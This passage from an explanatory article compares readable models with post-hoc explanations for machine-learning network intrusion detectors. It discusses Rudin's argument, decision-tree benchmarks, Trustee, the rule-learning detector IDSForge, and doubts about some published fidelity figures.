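Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that consequential decisions should rely on models that people can read. A surrogate, a second model that explains the first, can't match the original everywhere, because then it could replace the original. If a surrogate agrees with a detector on 90% of flows, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust either model. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the detector may use different features, as the VPN tree did. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

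The 90% argument is the weakest of these, because an analyst can run both models on the flow that raised the alert and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. This check doesn't resolve the objection about features.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, as flow records mostly do, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin's example is a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about it, which significantly improved the predictions. The most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

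Subasi and colleagues make a similar argument about intrusion detection. They compared three kinds of model on their two datasets, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | 5G testbed | UDPLag |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.9991 | 0.9966 |
| Neural network | 0.9992 | 0.9846 |
| Linear classifier | 0.9817 | 0.9440 |

They also cite studies in which decision trees scored 0.99 or more on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, and conclude that the available datasets don't require neural networks. Their own network had only two hidden layers of ten units, but Fu and colleagues found a similar result with a larger network, a transformer. On eight features from CIC-IDS-2017, the transformer had an F1 score of 96.3%, compared with 99.4% for a single decision tree.

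This is good evidence that the datasets are easy, but weaker evidence that attacks on a real network are easy to detect. Some of the datasets are easy because they contain shortcuts, and the trees can use those too. Subasi and colleagues also trained their trees with the software's default settings, which don't limit tree size, and printed only the top three levels. They advise starting with trees, but they include random forests and boosted trees, which don't have a single path to read.

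Even a small decision tree may need explaining. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Decision trees usually count as interpretable, yet their paths often contain tests that don't affect the prediction.

### The case for explaining complex detectors

Responding directly to Rudin, Jacobs and colleagues consider readable models generally impractical for network problems because the data are so complex. Experts would have to work out the important patterns by hand, while a model can learn them in training. People can then check what the model has learned by extracting a tree from it.

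Their experiments support the second part of this argument better than the first. They used the extracted trees to find serious flaws in published detectors with nearly perfect scores, without having to build a replacement. This matters to an organisation that has bought a detector and can query it but not redesign it.

But Jacobs and colleagues didn't show that readable models would have performed worse. If the three-test VPN tree had been the detector, it would have scored as well as the neural network on the test data and been just as unreliable elsewhere. Its explanation would have been correct, though, because its verdicts depend on only three bytes. A readable model can still learn shortcuts, but they are easier to find.

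The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of data. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for meaningful features such as packet counts. Some of the detectors Jacobs and colleagues examined take raw bytes or thousands of header bits as input. A tree that tests one bit of the TCP options is easy to follow, but even an expert may not know why that bit should indicate an attack.

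### How IDSForge learns its rules

IDSForge, which Fu and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses a neural network to write the rules and then detects attacks with the rules alone. It learns only from normal traffic. Each server has its own set of rules, because traffic to a single server is relatively stable. The process has four steps:

1. The neural network reads a normal flow, described by eight features, and outputs a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Together, these limits form a box around the flow. The network also chooses which features to leave out of the rule.
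2. Training adjusts the boxes so that they admit similar normal flows but leave little room for attacks.
3. A compiler merges the boxes for each server into a smaller set that covers the same flows. It then translates them into rules for Suricata, the signature-based detection system.
4. Suricata accepts a flow if it meets every condition of at least one rule for its server, and otherwise raises an alert. The explanation consists of the nearest rule and the conditions that the flow broke.

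Fu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted web flow with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 forward packets. The network turns it into this rule:

430 ≤ mean packet length ≤ 610 and 9 ≤ forward packets ≤ 22

Another flow to the same server might have a mean packet length of 60 bytes and 15 forward packets. It would break only the first condition, so if this rule is the nearest, the alert would show packet length as the problem, with both the observed value and the normal range.

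The second step has to balance two aims. Of the five terms that training minimises, these two pull in opposite directions:

coverage term = −Σ log(u(j) − l(j))

tightness term = V / (N + ε)

Here l(j) and u(j) are the limits for feature j, V is the volume of the box, N is the number of normal flows inside it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The coverage term is large when the ranges are narrow, so it discourages boxes that fit only one flow. The tightness term is large when a big box contains few flows. Removing the tightness term lowered the F1 score on CIC-IDS-2017 by 27.5 percentage points.

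Normal traffic changes, so IDSForge can also update its rules. When the rate of operator-confirmed false alarms exceeds 1%, it generates artificial normal flows from the existing rules, retrains the network on these and the false alarms, and adds the new rules to the old ones. Fu and colleagues prove that any flow the old rules accepted will still pass. This protects normal traffic, but it also means an update never closes a gap that lets attacks through, so an operator has to tighten or remove the faulty rule by hand.

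### Comparing explainers on an autoencoder

Fu and colleagues also tested how well four post-hoc methods, including Trustee, LIME and LEMNA, could imitate an autoencoder trained on normal flows. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models around a flow, so it can follow a more complicated boundary.

The fourth, SCD-Tree, comes from *Dissect Black Box* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It splits normal traffic into groups so that the detector's outputs within each group are as similar as possible. For each group, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives uncertainty estimates with its predictions, helps to set upper and lower limits for each feature. Any flow outside all the resulting ranges counts as an anomaly.

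The table shows how often each method's verdict matched the autoencoder's, according to Fu and colleagues. The TON-IoT dataset combines Internet-of-Things and ordinary network traffic.

| Method | CIC-IDS-2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, combined | 15.9% | 15.2% | 13.4% |
| LEMNA, combined | 16.9% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| Trustee | 50.7% | 59.6% | 46.9% |
| SCD-Tree | 94.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |

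The results for LIME and LEMNA are weak evidence of how well they explain a single alert, which is what they were designed to do. Fu and colleagues combined many local explanations into one model and used that model alone to label flows. The LIME version labelled more than 97% of normal flows as attacks on every dataset, which suggests that combining the explanations worked badly. Other researchers got very different results with combined LIME explanations of an autoencoder on CIC-IDS-2017. The fidelity of the combined explanations was 69% for Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, and 92% for Zhang and colleagues.

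Three differences between the tests may explain why Trustee's results in Fu and colleagues' test seem incompatible with the fidelity of 0.99 that Jacobs and colleagues reported. Jacobs and colleagues explained other detectors, including a random forest. They measured fidelity with F1 or R², whereas Fu and colleagues counted matching yes/no verdicts. Probably most important, Fu and colleagues gave every method only normal flows, whereas Jacobs and colleagues also gave Trustee attack traffic. For Kitsune, they used 300,000 packets, split between normal and anomalous ones.

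A decision tree needs examples of both labels to learn the boundary between them. Suppose an autoencoder flags flows with a mean packet length below 100 or above 1,200 bytes, and the training data contains only normal flows, which all lie between 200 and 1,000 bytes. The autoencoder labels every training flow normal, so a tree trained on those labels learns to label every flow normal. If 20% of the test flows are attacks that the autoencoder flags, the tree misses all of them. SCD-Tree avoids this problem because it describes the normal traffic and rejects everything else.

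An anomaly detector's training data contains only normal traffic, so running Trustee on that data, as Jacobs and colleagues advise, could easily produce a poor tree. Trustee is a better choice when recordings of attacks are available, and SCD-Tree when they are not.

The exact percentages in the table are doubtful. For CIC-IDS-2017, Fu and colleagues report that Trustee's tree caught 99.81% of attacks and accepted 38.44% of normal flows. Li and colleagues had earlier published the same two numbers, but swapped. The rates for LIME also match those of Li and colleagues to the last digit on all three datasets, which is very unlikely in a new experiment.

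The fidelity figures also appear to measure something else. If 20% of the test flows are attacks, Trustee's tree labels this share of all flows correctly:

0.2 × 99.81% + 0.8 × 38.44% = 50.71%

This is exactly the fidelity that Fu and colleagues report, and the same calculation reproduces the other three figures for that dataset. But the calculation compares the tree with the true labels. Comparing the tree with the autoencoder would give the same result only if the autoencoder made no mistakes.

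Two other papers give some support to the finding that Trustee does poorly with normal traffic alone. Li and colleagues measured fidelities of 49%, 52% and 48% for Trustee on autoencoders for the same three datasets, and Zhang and colleagues measured 49% on CIC-IDS-2017. But the two papers share several researchers, and each proposes a competitor to Trustee.

### What perfect fidelity leaves open

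IDSForge has a fidelity of 100% in the same comparison. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is true by definition, because the detector's rules are also its explanation. Any decision tree used as a detector would also get 100%, however many attacks it missed. Fu and colleagues suggest comparing the methods by how many flows they label correctly instead. IDSForge does very well on that measure, but this compares a new detector with imitations of a different one.

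Even exact rules can allow more than one explanation of an alert. Suppose the server in the earlier example has a second rule, for short exchanges with a mean packet length of 40 to 80 bytes and 1 to 4 forward packets. The flow with 60-byte packets and 15 forward packets breaks both rules. Its packets are too short for the first rule, and it has too many forward packets for the second.

IDSForge reports only the nearest rule, and which one is nearest depends on how it rescales the features. If it divides packet lengths by 1,500 and packet counts by 100, the flow is 0.25 from the first rule and 0.11 from the second, so IDSForge attributes the alert to the packet count. If it divides packet counts by 30 instead, the distance to the second rule becomes 0.37, and it attributes the alert to packet length. Both explanations are true, but an analyst needs to know which kind of normal traffic the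 comparison uses, just as they need to know the baseline in SHAP.

Perfect fidelity also doesn't rule out shortcuts. Training on normal traffic alone prevents IDSForge from learning patterns tied to the attack labels. But the normal flows in CIC-IDS-2017 are simulated, so a narrow range could reflect how the simulation software behaves. Attacks could then stand out because other tools produced them. Fu and colleagues didn't test altered attacks like the ones that exposed the Heartbleed detector's reliance on a shortcut. Such a test would be easy to design for IDSForge, since its rules specify which values pass.

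Another problem is the number of rules, which is 15,850 in IDSForge for CIC-IDS-2017. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 44 hours, not counting the time needed to work out how they overlap. There are about 35 times as many rules as there are paths in the 899-node tree that Jacobs and colleagues had to prune before they could read it. Rudin notes that people can handle only about five to nine items at once. The whole set of rules exceeds that limit, although a single IDSForge rule, with at most eight features, fits within it.

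IDSForge is readable enough for an analyst handling one alert, who needs to read only one rule, and for an operator investigating a missed attack, who can look up the rule that let it pass. It is much harder to work out what the whole detector would accept, or to be sure that no combination of rules leaves a dangerous gap.

Finally, the accuracy figures come from benchmarks. On CIC-IDS-2017, IDSForge caught 99.64% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of normal flows, and its main test set contained as many attacks as normal flows. On a network with 1,000 normal flows for every attack, the same rates would produce about 3.4 false alarms for every real one, so roughly three-quarters of alarms would be false.

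A more demanding test used only Monday's normal traffic for training and still reached an F1 score of 97.55% on attacks from the whole week. This is encouraging, but all the traffic came from the same testbed. In Suricata, F1 was 0.69 to 2.11 percentage points lower than in the offline tests, mainly because Suricata calculates the features while a flow is still in progress. The Suricata test replayed recorded traffic, and Fu and colleagues leave large-scale tests on live networks for future work.

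### When each choice makes sense

A team building a new detector from flow features should start with a readable model, such as a small decision tree. It can train the tree and a complex model on the same traffic from its own network, then compare them on later traffic, including attacks that neither model has seen. If the tree catches nearly as many attacks with no more false alarms, there is little reason to deploy the complex model. The case for the tree is stronger if alerts trigger automatic blocking, because an operator can check a rule before it blocks anyone. The tree has this advantage only if it stays small and someone reads its rules.

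A team with only normal traffic can't train an ordinary decision tree to recognise attacks. It could use range rules like IDSForge's if traffic to each server is fairly stable and someone regularly reviews the rules. Rules for servers whose use changes every week would need frequent updates, and each update would widen the range of traffic that passes.

Post-hoc explanation is better when the detector already exists and the team can't replace it, or when the inputs are raw packets or long sequences that have no obvious features. It also makes sense when a complex model catches important attacks that the best readable model misses. The team should measure that advantage on its own network, because differences on public datasets are often tiny and may come from shortcuts.

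A middle course is to extract rules from a complex detector and deploy them in its place. Li and colleagues designed their method partly for this purpose. Once deployed, the rules need to catch many attacks and raise few false alarms, but they no longer need to match the original detector closely. If that detector is flawed, rules that disagree with it may even perform better.
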